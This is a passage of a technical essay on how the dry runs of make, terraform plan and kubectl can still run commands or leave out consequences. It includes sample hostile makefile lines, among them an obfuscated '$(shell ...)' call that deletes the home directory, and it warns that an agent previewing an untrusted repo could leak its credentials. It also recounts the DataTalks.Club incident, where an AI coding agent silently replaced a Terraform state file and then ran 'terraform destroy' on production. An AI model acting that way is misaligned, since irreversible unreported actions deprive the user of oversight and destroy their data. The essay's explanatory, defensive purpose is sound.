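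Some people want `-n` to show every nested recipe and others want it to run nothing, but no single flag can do both. Smith is right if the preview has to include the nested recipes. But it seems possible to add a second, stricter option that prints marked lines without running them. Its preview would be incomplete, but that is acceptable for someone whose main concern is not to change anything.

Jacobson (2021), in *Document nested -n bomb diffusion*, had asked for something similar a year earlier, jokingly named `--dry-run-100%`. Failing that, Jacobson wanted the manual to include either a way to guarantee that nothing runs, without editing other people's makefiles, or an acknowledgement that there is none. In the 2022 discussion, Smith accepted that commands running under `-n` could have "unexpected or even unpleasant consequences" and was willing to add a short note to the man page, but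 insisted that the full manual was the place to learn how `make` works.

### When the second make never receives -n

`make` relies on `MAKEFLAGS` to pass `-n` to the second `make`, but a recipe can prevent this. For example, `MAKEFLAGS= $(MAKE) -C docs clean` empties the variable before starting `make` in the `docs` directory. Programmers sometimes do this so that options meant for the main build don't affect a separate one. Under `-n`, the line still runs because it contains `$(MAKE)`, but the second `make` doesn't receive `-n`, so it actually cleans `docs`.

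The same can happen without anyone changing `MAKEFLAGS`. The command `ssh build-server $(MAKE) clean` starts the second `make` on another machine, and `ssh` doesn't normally send this variable along, so someone who types `make -n` to preview a clean-up would carry it out on the server. Containers create the same risk because they also start with their own environment variables.

### Recipes that call plain make

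As a workaround, Jacobson suggested writing plain `make` instead of `$(MAKE)`, so that `make -n` prints the line without running it. This is safer, but the preview no longer shows the commands that the inner `make` would run. If the makefile in `docs` deletes a directory of hand-written pages, the user sees only `make -C docs clean`.

The same gap appears when a makefile stores `$(MAKE)` in another variable. `make` searches the recipe for `$(MAKE)` before expanding variables, so it doesn't recognize the line as a recursive call unless the line is marked with `+`.

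| Recipe line | What `make -n` does |
|---|---|
| `$(MAKE) -C docs clean` | Prints the line, then the recipes in `docs` |
| `$(MAKE) -C docs clean; rm -rf tmp` | Prints the same and deletes `tmp` |
| `+rm -rf tmp` | Prints the line and deletes `tmp` |
| `MAKEFLAGS= $(MAKE) -C docs clean` | Prints the line and cleans `docs` for real |
| `make -C docs clean` | Prints the line only |
| `$(CLEAN_DOCS)`, where that variable holds `$(MAKE) -C docs clean` | Prints the line only |

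The first and last two rows all show `make -C docs clean`, so the user can't tell from that line alone whether the preview is complete. A message such as "Entering directory" after it, as in Sumegi's output, suggests that the second `make` started. If there is no such message, the user can run `make -n -C docs clean` separately to see the missing recipes. Jacobson accepted this extra work as a drawback of the method.

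### One line that changes every recipe

Normally `make` starts a new shell for each line of a recipe. If `.ONESHELL` appears anywhere in the makefile, `make` passes each recipe to a single shell all at once, according to GNU's *Using One Shell*. In the source code, `make` then treats the whole recipe as one line, so a single `$(MAKE)` causes all of it to run even under `-n`.

```
clean:
	rm -rf build
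	$(MAKE) -C docs clean
```

`make -n clean` prints the `rm` and runs only the last line, unless `.ONESHELL:` appears anywhere in the file, in which case the same command deletes `build`.

Smith (2015) defended this behavior in reply to an earlier bug report. People use `.ONESHELL` so that one line can set a shell variable and the next can pass it to `$(MAKE)`. If `make` ran only the second line, the variable would be empty and the call would often fail. This is a good reason for the design, but it is still worth checking for `.ONESHELL` before any dry run.

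`make --dry-run` was executing the recipes in Jonny's makefile, which used `.ONESHELL`. Jonny reported that adding `-$(MAKEFLAGS)` to the nested calls fixed the problem. MadScientist objected that this was incorrect and that needing it meant something else was wrong. The code was private and Jonny couldn't reproduce the fault in a small example, so the cause remained unknown.

### Commands that run before any recipe

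`make` reads all the makefiles before it decides which recipes to run. The `-n` option stops recipes from running, but a makefile can also start programs while `make` is reading it, and those still run.

Commands that still run under `make -n` usually do so through the `shell` function. The line `FILES := $(shell ls src)` runs `ls src` as soon as `make` reads it and stores the output in `FILES`. The assignment operator `!=` also runs a command immediately. With `=` in place of `:=`, `make` runs `ls src` only when it needs the value of `FILES`. GNU's *The shell Function* gives the general rule that these commands run when `make` expands the call. A call inside a recipe therefore runs under `-n` too, because `make` has to expand the line to print it.

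Most uses are harmless, such as looking up a version number. But a call can also create or delete a directory, and the dry run's output may not mention it.

Even under `-n`, `make` may also rebuild the makefile itself. A makefile can include other makefiles, which some projects generate from their source files. After reading the makefiles, `make` runs the recipe for any that has a rule and is out of date, then reads them all again. According to GNU's manual, it does this because an out-of-date makefile would produce the wrong preview. This is reasonable, but the recipe can contain any command.

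`make` treats missing files as out of date, and a freshly downloaded project often lacks its generated makefiles, so the first `make -n` there may run more commands than later ones. The user can prevent a makefile from being rebuilt by naming it as something to build. For example, `make -f mfile -n mfile foo` prints the recipe for `mfile` without running it, then previews `foo` using the existing contents of `mfile`. The user would have to name every makefile that has a rule for rebuilding it, and commands in `$(shell ...)` would still run.

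### Makefiles from strangers

This is manageable in a project whose authors are trying to be helpful. In an unfamiliar repository, however, typing `make -n` can let the makefile's author run any command with the user's permissions. Hiding such a command is easy, because it needs only one `$(shell ...)` line at the top of the file.

A message on the Zsh Mailing List (2025) raised this problem with a proposed change to tab completion, the shell feature that finishes a half-typed word. The change would have expanded `$(shell ...)` to find the names of things a user could build. If the makefile contained `TARGETS := $(shell rm -rf ~)`, pressing Tab after `make` could have tried to delete the user's home directory. The message argued that people expect `make` to run commands and should examine untrusted makefiles first, but are less likely to expect danger from completion. They are surely also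 less likely to expect it from an option called `--dry-run`.

Some software starts the dry run automatically. Makefile Tools, an extension for Microsoft's editor VS Code, runs `make --dry-run` and analyses the output to learn the project's structure. The code in Makefile Tools' *Remove dry-run popup, replace with configureOnOpen questions (#573)* includes a warning that `$(shell)` or recursive calls may still execute, and offers a saved build log as an alternative.

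VS Code asks whether the user trusts a folder and, if not, opens it in Restricted Mode. In Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo Based Attacks* (2026), a VS Code team member who goes by Tyriar recommended this mode for unfamiliar repositories, even though it means giving up features such as debugging. Tyriar also argued that turning off automatic tasks by default wouldn't protect someone who then trusted a malicious folder. With `make`, too, the important decision is whether to let it read the makefile at all.

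An agent asked to tidy up a project it has just downloaded might run `make -n clean` before `make clean` as a precaution, but the first command could already send the agent's passwords to a stranger. A harness that allows `make -n` without asking, because it is a dry run, in effect allows any command the makefile's author writes. Other dry runs, including `terraform plan`, can also start programs chosen by a project's files.

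It is safer to read the makefile in a text viewer, along with any files it includes and any scripts its recipes call. In a long file, it helps to search for `shell`, `!=`, `include`, `MAKE` and `.ONESHELL`, and for recipe lines that start with `+`. This search works well unless the makefile's author is hiding commands, which they can do by assembling a function name from pieces. For example, `$(call sh$(EMPTY)ell,rm -rf ~)` runs the same deletion without containing the word "shell".

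Asking `make` only to list what it can build can still run commands. GNU's release notes for development version 4.4.90 describe a `--print-targets` option that runs no recipes and rebuilds no makefiles. But `make` still has to read the makefile, and that can trigger `$(shell ...)`. Someone who needs `make`'s own output should run it on a copy of the project in an isolated environment, with no passwords and no network connection.

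## Plans computed from recorded state: terraform plan

Terraform creates, changes and deletes cloud resources such as servers, databases and networks. Its dry run, `terraform plan`, compares what exists with what the user wants, much as rsync's does. But rsync can read everything in the destination directory, whereas a cloud account may hold thousands of resources that belong to other projects, so Terraform keeps its own record of the resources it manages. If that record is missing or wrong, the plan can be badly wrong.

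### Configuration, state file and cloud

The user describes the resources they want in text files called the configuration. A separate state file records which real resource each entry corresponds to and the settings that resource had when Terraform last checked. For example, the entry `aws_db_instance.main` might correspond to a database called `shop-prod` in the user's AWS account. Terraform communicates with each cloud through a plugin called a provider.

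By default, according to HashiCorp's reference page *terraform plan command*, `terraform plan` first fetches from the cloud the current settings of every resource in the state file, a step known as refreshing. It then compares those settings with the configuration and proposes changes that would make the resources match it. HashiCorp develops Terraform, and its `terraform apply` command can carry out the proposed changes.

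| In the configuration? | In the state file? | In the cloud? | What the plan shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same settings | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, with different settings | Update or replace |
| Yes | Yes | No, because someone deleted it | Create |
| No | Yes | Yes | Destroy |
| Yes | No | Yes | Create a second one |
| No | No | Yes | Nothing |

When a user removes a resource's entry from the configuration, Terraform plans to delete the resource. If a resource exists but the state file doesn't list it, Terraform plans to create another, because it refreshes only the resources in that file.

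Refreshing seems to work well for resources in the record. *Demo* (2026), a paper about a monitoring tool called tfdrift, describes a test on 847 Terraform-managed resources in an AWS sandbox. The researchers made 62 changes outside Terraform, and `terraform plan` flagged all of them. But 34 were autoscaling changes, in which the cloud adjusts the number of servers to match demand, so a reviewer would have had to find the eight security changes among many routine ones.

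### Reading a plan

This plan, slightly shortened, contains one change of each main kind:

```
  # aws_instance.web will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_instance" "web" {
      ~ instance_type = "t3.small" -> "t3.large"
    }

  # aws_db_instance.main must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "main" {
      ~ address           = "shop-prod.abc.rds.amazonaws.com" -> (known after apply)
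      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

  # aws_s3_bucket.reports will be created
  + resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
      + arn    = (known after apply)
      + bucket = "shop-reports"
    }

  # aws_instance.old will be destroyed
  - resource "aws_instance" "old" {
      - id = "i-0a1b2c3d" -> null
    }

Plan: 2 to add, 1 to change, 2 to destroy.
```

The marks `~`, `+` and `-` mean update, create and destroy. The dangerous line is marked `-/+`, which means destroy and then create a replacement. Somebody has turned on encryption for the database, probably to improve security. The provider can't encrypt an existing database, so Terraform would delete it and create an empty one.

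The summary counts a replacement twice, once under "add" and once under "destroy". The two deletions here are the old server and the database, and the summary doesn't show that one of them is part of a replacement. Terraform can also create the replacement before destroying the original, which it marks `+/-`, but it doesn't copy the old database's contents across.

Changes marked "updated in-place" are usually harmless, but to change a server's `instance_type`, the AWS provider has to stop the server and start it again. The plan doesn't show this interruption.

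Applying a plan may also leave a resource in place even though its line is marked `-`. HashiCorp's *Plan Modification*, a guide for provider developers, gives the example of a resource that can't be deleted through the cloud's API. Applying the plan only removes the resource from the state file, and the user has to delete the real one on a website. Since Terraform 1.3, provider developers can add a warning about this to the plan.

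### Saved plans and plain apply

On its own, `terraform plan` prints a plan but doesn't save it. If the user then runs `terraform apply`, Terraform makes a new plan, which may differ from the first, prints it and waits for the user to type "yes". With `-auto-approve`, Terraform prints the new plan and carries it out without waiting, so nobody has a chance to notice any difference beforehand.

The option `-out=tfplan` saves the plan to a file, and `terraform apply tfplan` carries it out. The apply command doesn't ask for approval, since the user is supposed to have reviewed the plan already. The file includes a copy of the configuration and the values of its variables, so later edits to the configuration don't affect the plan. This avoids the mistake of previewing one command and running another, which is easy to make with `git clean`.

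The plan file isn't directly readable, but `terraform show tfplan` prints the plan. Adding `-json` produces a version that a script can search, as HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* shows. A replacement appears in the JSON as the two actions `delete` and `create`, so a search for `delete` finds replacements as well as plain deletions. The plan file can also contain passwords in plain text, even if Terraform hides them on the screen, so sending it to a colleague for approval could expose them.

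A saved plan limits what the real run can do. The provider has to produce every value that the plan specifies, and Terraform reports a "Provider produced inconsistent result" error if it doesn't. But Terraform checks this after the provider has responded, so the error can appear after the change has already happened.

Terraform also rejects a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was made, for example because a colleague has applied something else. It does not refresh the state again before applying a saved plan, so the plan can still be out of date if someone has made a change directly in the cloud.

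To preview a full deletion, the user can run `terraform plan -destroy`, adding `-out` to save the plan. `terraform destroy` makes the same kind of plan, covering everything in the state file, then shows the warning "There is no undo" and prompts for confirmation.

### Values that aren't known yet

"(known after apply)" marks a value that Terraform can't determine while planning. Often the cloud provider will assign it, as with the address of a new database. The rule about matching the plan doesn't apply to these values, because the plan contains no value to match.

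They can also cause a plan to list changes that never happen. A HashiCorp support article gives an example in which the plan ends with "2 to change" but the apply reports only one change. The configuration contains two resources, `test1` and `test2`, and a data source, which looks something up without managing it.

1. The user changes a setting of `test1`.
2. The data source has a line, `depends_on`, that makes it wait for `test1`. Terraform therefore can't read it until the apply.
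3. `test2` takes a setting from the data source. The plan shows that setting changing from "some data example" to "(known after apply)" and counts an update.
4. During the apply, Terraform changes `test1`, reads the data source and gets the same value as before. It leaves `test2` alone.

HashiCorp's *The combination of meta argument depends on with Data Resources* recommends removing `depends_on` from data sources where possible, because Terraform can usually work out the order from the references between entries. It makes an exception for dependencies that Terraform can't detect, such as a data source that reads a file another resource modifies.

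An unnecessary update in the plan is better than a missing one, although people who see false alarms every day may stop reading carefully. An unnecessary replacement is more serious, because Terraform may delete the old resource. If an unknown value belongs to a setting that can't change in place, Terraform plans a replacement in case the value is different, and the deletion may happen before Terraform has determined that the value is the same.

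### What a plan leaves out

With no state file, Terraform plans to create everything in the configuration. This is correct for a new project, so if an existing system's state file is missing, the plan looks like an ordinary first deployment. A state file from another project is worse, because Terraform will treat that project's resources as part of the current one and plan to delete any that the current configuration doesn't include.

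Two options narrow the comparison further. `-target` limits the plan to named resources and their dependencies. This can help with recovery from a mistake, but HashiCorp advises against routine use because differences elsewhere can go unnoticed. A later apply without `-target` may also include many more changes than the targeted plan listed. `-refresh=false` makes planning faster by skipping the check of the cloud's current settings, but HashiCorp warns that the result may be "an incomplete or incorrect plan".

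Even with a correct state file and no special options, deleting one resource can also delete things the plan doesn't list. AWS normally deletes a server's main disk along with the server. If a storage bucket has `force_destroy` enabled, Terraform deletes all the files in it before deleting the bucket, but the plan lists only the bucket. Deleting an AWS database can also delete its automated backups, which the user may have been counting on to undo a mistake. These unlisted deletions are much like those of the files inside `drafts/` in the `git clean` example.

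The plan also omits provisioners, which are scripts attached to a resource that Terraform runs after creating the resource or, if the configuration requests it, before destroying it. Applying a plan that shows only a `+` line for a new server could therefore also run a script that empties a database somewhere else.

### Programs that run during planning

Unlike a provisioner, a data source can run its code during the dry run. Terraform reads data sources while planning when possible, according to HashiCorp's *Data Sources*, and one kind, called `external`, gets its value by running a program on the user's machine:

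```
data "external" "version" {
  program = ["bash", "./version.sh"]
}
```

If `version.sh` deletes a directory, running `terraform plan` deletes it. According to an old copy of Terraform's documentation, the program should have "no observable side-effects", but Terraform does not enforce this. The same page says that the program receives all of Terraform's environment variables, which often include the passwords for the cloud account. The security blogger vicevirus points out that the program could send them to someone else.

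In *Terraform data external resource bash script executing while run terraform plan*, a user on HashiCorp's forum had a bash script that ran during both `plan` and `apply`, and asked how to skip it during `plan`. Skipping it isn't simple, because Terraform needs the script's output to calculate the rest of the plan. A script that has to change something could instead be a provisioner, which runs only during `apply`, but then the plan won't show it.

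`terraform plan` starts provider programs, which can make changes of their own. Older versions of the Azure provider tried to register about 60 services with the user's Azure subscription whenever they started, according to HashiCorp's *Terraform AzureRM provider 5.0 now generally available*. Registering a service makes it available for use, so a dry run could make a small change to the account. HashiCorp acknowledges that these might include services a team didn't intend to use. Version 5.0 registers none by default.

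An unfamiliar Terraform project therefore needs the same caution as an unfamiliar makefile. Searching it for `data "external"` is a sensible start, but the search should include any modules, which are reusable configuration that `terraform init` may download from elsewhere. A provider from an unknown publisher is harder to check because it can run any code, even if the configuration has no `external` entry.

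### Plans that succeed and applies that fail

Terraform can produce a plan without checking whether the changes would succeed in the cloud. In one case on a forum for Genesys Cloud, a call-centre service, the plan listed a new stored response, but the apply failed because the library already held the maximum of 200 responses. Carnell (2024), in *Legacy Dev Forum Posts*, explained that during planning the provider only reads the existing record and cannot validate the change.

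The most detailed research on this problem is *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024). It describes Zodiac, a tool that finds rules Azure enforces but Terraform doesn't check beforehand, such as the rule that a virtual machine and its network card must be in the same region. Zodiac generated about 9,800 candidate rules, covering 52 types of Azure resource, from patterns in Terraform projects on GitHub. After statistical filtering, it tested each remaining candidate by deploying a configuration that followed the rule and a slightly altered copy that broke it. A candidate passed if the original worked and the copy failed for no other known reason. The researchers had 510 rules left after removing 29 that turned out to be wrong.

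About 75% of the failures in these tests came after the apply had started, when Terraform sent the cloud a request to create a resource. In another 2.4%, the deployment appeared to succeed but the result didn't match the configuration. Repairs can be extensive. For instance, if two networks have overlapping address ranges, Azure may accept both and reject only the later connection between them. The user then has to recreate the networks and everything inside them.

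Qiu and colleagues found violations in 85 of the roughly 4,200 projects they used for testing, or 2.0%. This isn't the failure rate for applies, because the figure misses violations of rules that Zodiac hasn't learned and excludes failures with other causes, such as a full quota or a missing permission. The 75% figure comes from configurations that were deliberately broken using Zodiac, so it describes when such failures happen, not how common they are.

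A much higher figure comes from Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*. They had AI models write configurations for 153 tasks in CloudFormation, Amazon's equivalent of Terraform, and deployed the results on AWS. Of those whose syntax passed a linter, which examines the text without contacting the cloud, 42.7% failed to deploy. However, `terraform plan` would probably have caught some of these errors. The researchers avoided Terraform partly because a failed apply doesn't roll itself back and can leave half-finished resources to clean up by hand.

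Studies of AI-written Terraform show that planning catches many errors. *TerraProbe* (2026) tested 96 security fixes by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. Of these, 87 passed `terraform validate`, which checks a configuration for internal errors, but only 38 produced a successful plan. Human-written code can fail too. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) tested the reference answers of a widely used Terraform benchmark, and only 59% completed `terraform plan`. Neither study measures how many of the successful plans would have failed at apply, which is what a user would most like to know.

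A failed apply is at its worst during a replacement. John (2026), in *The Terraform Plan Validation Gap That Caused a Production Outage*, describes a policy that gives an internet-facing service its permissions. Someone adds several permissions to it, and the plan shows, without any warnings, that a new policy will replace the old one. The apply deletes the old policy and then fails to create the new one, so the service has neither. The creation could fail, for example, because the new policy exceeds AWS's size limit. Where the cloud allows both versions to exist at once, `create_before_destroy` is safer because it keeps the old one until its replacement is ready.

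An apply can also fail when the finished resource would comply with a company's policy. HashiCorp's *Azure policy blocks Terraform apply while via the Azure Portal it works* explains that the Azure provider may need several requests to set up one resource. Partway through, the resource can have settings that break the policy, and Azure then blocks the apply.

Some providers can now check changes with the cloud service during planning. Version 5.0 of the Azure provider, for example, has an optional "preflight" check that can find policy violations, exceeded quotas and invalid values. Microsoft's documentation for a related provider gives the example of a network with the invalid address range `10.0.0.0/160`, which preflight rejects before the apply starts. The check covers only some resources and can't include values that are still unknown. It seems well worth turning on, but HashiCorp says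 it doesn't replace validation during the apply.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026, an AI agent ran a Terraform command that deleted the servers and database of DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Most of the detail comes from *How I Dropped Our Production Database* by Alexey Grigorev (2026), who was the person in charge. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* gives the same outline but relies on Grigorev's post and a news report.

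Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS. The agent advised keeping the new site separate from the course platform, but Grigorev put both in the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

At about 10 pm, Grigorev let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. The state file was still on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began creating a second copy. Grigorev noticed the long list of creations, asked the agent about it and cancelled the apply, but Terraform had already created some of the duplicates. The plan had contained a clear warning, but nobody read it until the apply was running.

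Grigorev then asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the real course platform.

The agent then said that it couldn't finish the job with the AWS tool and would run `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates. But `terraform destroy` deletes the resources listed in the state file, which now described the real platform. Around 11 pm, the command deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the production system. Grigorev describes it in his timeline as an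 "auto-approve" command, so Terraform would not have waited for a "yes".

The database's snapshots were gone too. AWS's event log showed a backup made at 2 am, but Grigorev couldn't open it. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to the monthly bill, and AWS found a snapshot that customers couldn't see and restored the data about 24 hours after the deletion. One table, `courses_answer`, contained 1,943,200 rows.

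If the agent had run `terraform plan -destroy` after replacing the state file, the plan would have listed the database, the network and the other production resources, each marked with a `-`. Grigorev wanted to delete only the duplicates, but the plan would have left out any that still existed unless the old state file included them.

A quick look might not have been enough, though. The duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals, so both would have had the same Terraform names. Someone expecting duplicates could have assumed `aws_db_instance.main` was one of them. Grigorev could have told them apart by looking up their AWS-assigned identifiers in the AWS console. If the configuration gave the database a fixed name, the presence of a database should have been alarming, because AWS doesn't allow two with the same name in one account and region.

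The plan would not have listed the snapshots. At most, the database's entry would have included the setting `delete_automated_backups = true`, one line among dozens, and a reader would have had to know what it meant. The plan also would not have shown that the state file had changed since the previous command, or how much data the database held. Even so, Grigorev had stopped the earlier apply after seeing an odd list of resources, so he probably would have stopped again if he had seen production resources marked for deletion.

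Grigorev took the blame for treating `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` "as something that could be delegated", and now reviews every plan and runs the commands personally. Grigorev also moved the state file to shared storage, so that it can't be left behind on an old computer, and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. A nightly job restores the latest backup and runs a query on it to check that it works.

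Another of the new safeguards is deletion protection, both in the Terraform configuration and in AWS. Terraform's version, `prevent_destroy`, stops a plan with an error if the plan would delete the resource, but this protection no longer applies if someone removes the resource's whole entry from the configuration. With AWS's version, the plan still lists the database for deletion, but AWS refuses the request during the apply.

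## Requests checked but not stored: kubectl --dry-run

`terraform plan` usually works out a change without submitting it to the cloud. In Kubernetes, `kubectl` can submit the change marked as a dry run, and the cluster processes it almost to the end but doesn't save the result.

A Kubernetes user describes what should exist, and programs called controllers create it. According to Kubernetes' *API Overview*, everything in the system is an object, and every operation is a request to a program called the API server. Suppose someone submits a deployment, an object specifying three running copies of a web server. The API server checks the description and stores it in a database called etcd. Controllers watch the stored objects for changes and start three pods, one for each copy.

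A dry run covers only what the API server would do with the request. It can be accurate about the object the user names, but it leaves out everything the controllers would do afterwards.

### Client mode and server mode

Client mode only prints what `kubectl` would send, while server mode sends the request with the parameter `dryRun=All`.

In client mode, `kubectl delete` (Kubernetes, 2014, much revised since) doesn't look up a named object before printing its line. If the only pod is called `web`, the mistyped command `kubectl delete pod wbe --dry-run=client` still prints `pod "wbe" deleted (dry run)`. In server mode, the same command fails because the pod doesn't exist. Client mode is more useful with `--all`, because `kubectl` then has to get the list of pods from the server.

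A client dry run can still need a connection to the cluster. The Kubernetes report *kubectl apply --dry-run=client attempts to connect to the server* came from a user who wanted to check proposed configuration files on a machine that had no cluster credentials for security reasons. `kubectl` prompted for connection details and failed. A reply confirmed that the client dry run of `apply` was known to need access to the cluster.

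### What the server does with the request

Suppose `web.yaml` describes an existing deployment, and somebody has edited it to ask for five copies instead of three. `kubectl apply -f web.yaml --dry-run=server` normally sends this as a patch, a request to change part of an existing object. The server then does the following:

1. It checks that the user has permission to make the change.
2. It merges the patch with the stored deployment.
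3. It fills in default values for missing fields.
4. It runs admission controllers, which are additional rules that can modify the object or reject the request.
5. It validates the resulting object, and further admission controllers can still reject it.
6. It passes the object to the storage layer, which reports success without writing anything.

The server then returns the object it would have stored. By default, `kubectl` prints only a line such as `deployment.apps/web configured (server dry run)`, so the user has to add `-o yaml` to see the object.

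In Kubernetes' *package registry*, the storage functions for creating and deleting objects take a `dryRun` argument, so the dry run and the real run differ only at the last step, much as they do in `git clean`. Their errors should match too, because Kubernetes' design document, *KEP-576*, requires a dry run to fail if it tries to create an object that already exists or update one that doesn't.

For a dry-run deletion, the server checks the user's permission, runs the admission controllers and confirms that the object exists. It has nothing to merge or fill in. In Kubernetes' *delete.go*, the server passes the dry-run flag to the admission controllers so that they can avoid side effects.

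A server-side dry run requires the same permissions as a real run, according to Kubernetes' API documentation. An agent with read-only access therefore can't preview a deletion on the server, and an account that can preview one can normally carry it out. An administrator could probably limit an account to previews with a custom admission rule that rejects its deletions unless they are dry runs, since such rules receive both the user's identity and whether the request is a dry run.

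### Comparing with kubectl diff

The object returned by a server dry run can be hundreds of lines long, with only one changed number. `kubectl diff -f web.yaml` does the dry run and compares the result with the live object, as Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* explains. The command prints only the differences.

In the example, the user expects the number of copies to change from three to five. But a colleague may have fixed a fault by changing the live deployment to a newer image (the packaged program its pods run) without updating `web.yaml`. In that case, the difference also shows the image going back to the faulty version. A plain dry run would print the same "configured" line with or without that second change.

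`kubectl diff` shows what `kubectl apply` would change, so it doesn't help with `kubectl delete`. A feature request in Kubernetes' issue tracker gave an example of piping a generated configuration into `kubectl delete -f - --dry-run=server`. The output named the deployment but not its namespace, the section of the cluster it belonged to, so the same line could have referred to `myapp-dev` or `myapp-prod`. If the installed version doesn't print the namespace, the user can replace `delete` with `get`, remove the dry-run flag and add `-o yaml` to see each object's namespace.

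### Admission webhooks and declared side effects

Some admission controllers are part of the API server, so Kubernetes' developers could adapt them to dry runs. The one that enforces quotas normally updates its running totals but must not do so in a dry run. Two requests can therefore each pass a dry run even if there is only enough quota left for one. But companies can also add their own programs, called admission webhooks, which the API server contacts over the network. A webhook might add a logging program to every pod or reject images from unapproved sources. It might also have a side effect, such as reserving a network address in a company database.

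Each webhook's configuration has a field called `sideEffects`. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes two values for it: `None`, and `NoneOnDryRun` for a webhook that has side effects but suppresses them during dry runs. If a dry run would involve a webhook whose field has neither value, the API server fails the whole request without contacting the webhook. According to the field's description in Materialize's *mutating webhook.rs*, webhooks created through an older version of the API could also have the values `Some` or `Unknown`, and the server rejects dry runs that match those webhooks.

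Refusing the request is safer than skipping the webhook. If the server skipped it, the dry run would change nothing, but the user would see an ordinary success even if the webhook would have rejected the request or altered the object. An error is inconvenient, but users won't mistake it for a preview. Ansible's check mode, by contrast, skips commands whose effects it can't predict.

The refusal can stop software from working even when nobody has typed a dry-run command. Koski reported in *Juju 2.8 creates admission webhook without dry run support* that Istio, which manages network traffic between services, couldn't finish its setup on a cluster managed with Canonical's tool Juju. Istio validated the existing infrastructure as it started, and a webhook that Juju had installed didn't declare support for dry runs. Canonical later released a fix. The refusal has also affected deployment tools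 that use dry runs internally, as Kirillov's code change *fix(server-dry-run): fix "admission webhook ... does not support dry-run* shows.

Kubernetes doesn't check whether a declaration is true. If a webhook declares `None` but reserves an address every time the server contacts it, each dry run reserves an address. The API documentation guarantees that dry runs have no side effects, but for webhooks this is true only if their authors declare side effects accurately.

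Kubernetes provides some protection against this by requiring any webhook with side effects to have a way of correcting them later, since even in a real run another rule can reject the request after the webhook has acted. A periodic clean-up that releases unused addresses would also release those reserved by mistaken dry runs. A clean-up couldn't recall an email, though, and an author who got the declaration wrong may not have written the clean-up either.

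Webhook failures can also make a preview unreliable. By default, the API server rejects a request if a webhook returns an error or times out, but administrators can configure it to continue without that webhook. If a webhook with this setting is down during the dry run but working again by the real run, it may reject the real request or change it in ways the preview didn't show.

### What the returned object can't show

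Some values in the object returned by a dry run may not match those from the real run. Kubernetes gives each new object a random identifier and can also generate its name. The design document specifies that a dry run leaves both empty, because they would differ in the real run. The current documentation instead warns that the dry run's values will probably differ from the real ones.

The code seems to have changed in the same direction. Kubernetes' *package dryrun* (2022) includes a function that resets such fields, but Kubernetes' *package dryrun* (2025) doesn't. Either way, a script shouldn't reuse a generated name from a dry run in a later command.

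The documentation gives the same warning about network addresses that the server assigns, and about any field set by an admission controller that modifies objects. The last exception is broad, though in practice many webhooks make the same change every time. A webhook that inserts a random password or the current time won't.

The larger gap is that controllers don't act on objects the server hasn't stored. According to Knative, which runs web services on Kubernetes, a server dry run starts no pods and contacts no external systems. If someone mistypes the image name in `web.yaml`, the dry run can still succeed because nothing tries to download the image. The mistake appears when the new pods fail to start.

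A controller creates the pods through separate requests, which go through their own admission checks. So the edited deployment could pass its dry run even if the namespace has a quota of four pods. In the real run, the server would accept the deployment, and the controller would then fail to create the fifth pod.

A dry run of a deletion often omits the consequences that matter most. Scaling a deployment down to zero copies stops all its pods, although the API server doesn't process the request as a deletion. The dry run reports only that the deployment would be scaled.

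### Deleting a namespace

Consider a namespace called `shop`. It contains the `web` deployment with its three pods, a secret holding a password, and a persistent volume claim called `orders`. The claim is a request for storage, and the disk behind it holds the shop's order database. The command `kubectl delete namespace shop --dry-run=server` prints one line:

```
namespace "shop" deleted (server dry run)
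```

The output doesn't list the deployment, the pods, the secret or the claim. `kubectl delete` prints the type and name of each object for which it sends a delete request, and here it sends only one, for the namespace. An empty namespace with the same name would produce the same line.

In the real run, the API server marks the namespace, whose status changes to "Terminating", for deletion. A controller then lists everything in the namespace and deletes it, as Google Cloud's troubleshooting guide describes. Once the contents are gone, the controller lets the server remove the namespace, according to Kubernetes' namespace design document.

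The controller used to delete a namespace's contents in a partly random order. This was a security problem because it could delete a network policy, which restricts a pod's connections, while the pod was still running. Kubernetes' *KEP-5080* (2024) had the controller delete all the pods first, wait for them to stop, and then delete everything else in no particular order. This change became stable in version 1.34. The dry run doesn't list these deletions or show their order.

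The permission check doesn't cover the namespace's contents, because the controller deletes them under its own account. Someone who can delete the namespace but not secrets can therefore destroy the secret by deleting the namespace.

Rules that protect the contents don't affect the dry run either. Suppose a webhook forbids deleting the `orders` claim. The dry run of deleting the namespace succeeds because it includes no request to delete the claim. In the real run, the controller deletes the pods, and then the webhook rejects the request to delete `orders`. The namespace stays in "Terminating" with the data intact but the shop offline, and Kubernetes has no command to cancel the deletion.

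To see what is in the namespace, many people would run `kubectl get all -n shop`, but "all" is misleading. It includes pods and deployments but not secrets or persistent volume claims, so in this example it would leave out the order database. A fuller list comes from asking the server for every type of object that can belong to a namespace, then listing each type in turn:

```
kubectl api-resources --verbs=list --namespaced -o name |
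  xargs -n 1 kubectl get --show-kind --ignore-not-found -n shop
```

This is slow and prints a lot of clutter, but it would include `orders`. It still wouldn't show whether the disk behind the claim would also be deleted. That depends on the volume's reclaim policy, which `kubectl get pv` prints and which is usually "Delete" for disks that Kubernetes created automatically. With that policy, the order database would be deleted without being listed, much like the files in a storage bucket that Terraform deletes.

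Similar omissions occur with smaller deletions:

| Command, with `--dry-run=server` added | What the preview names | What else would happen in the real run |
|---|---|---|
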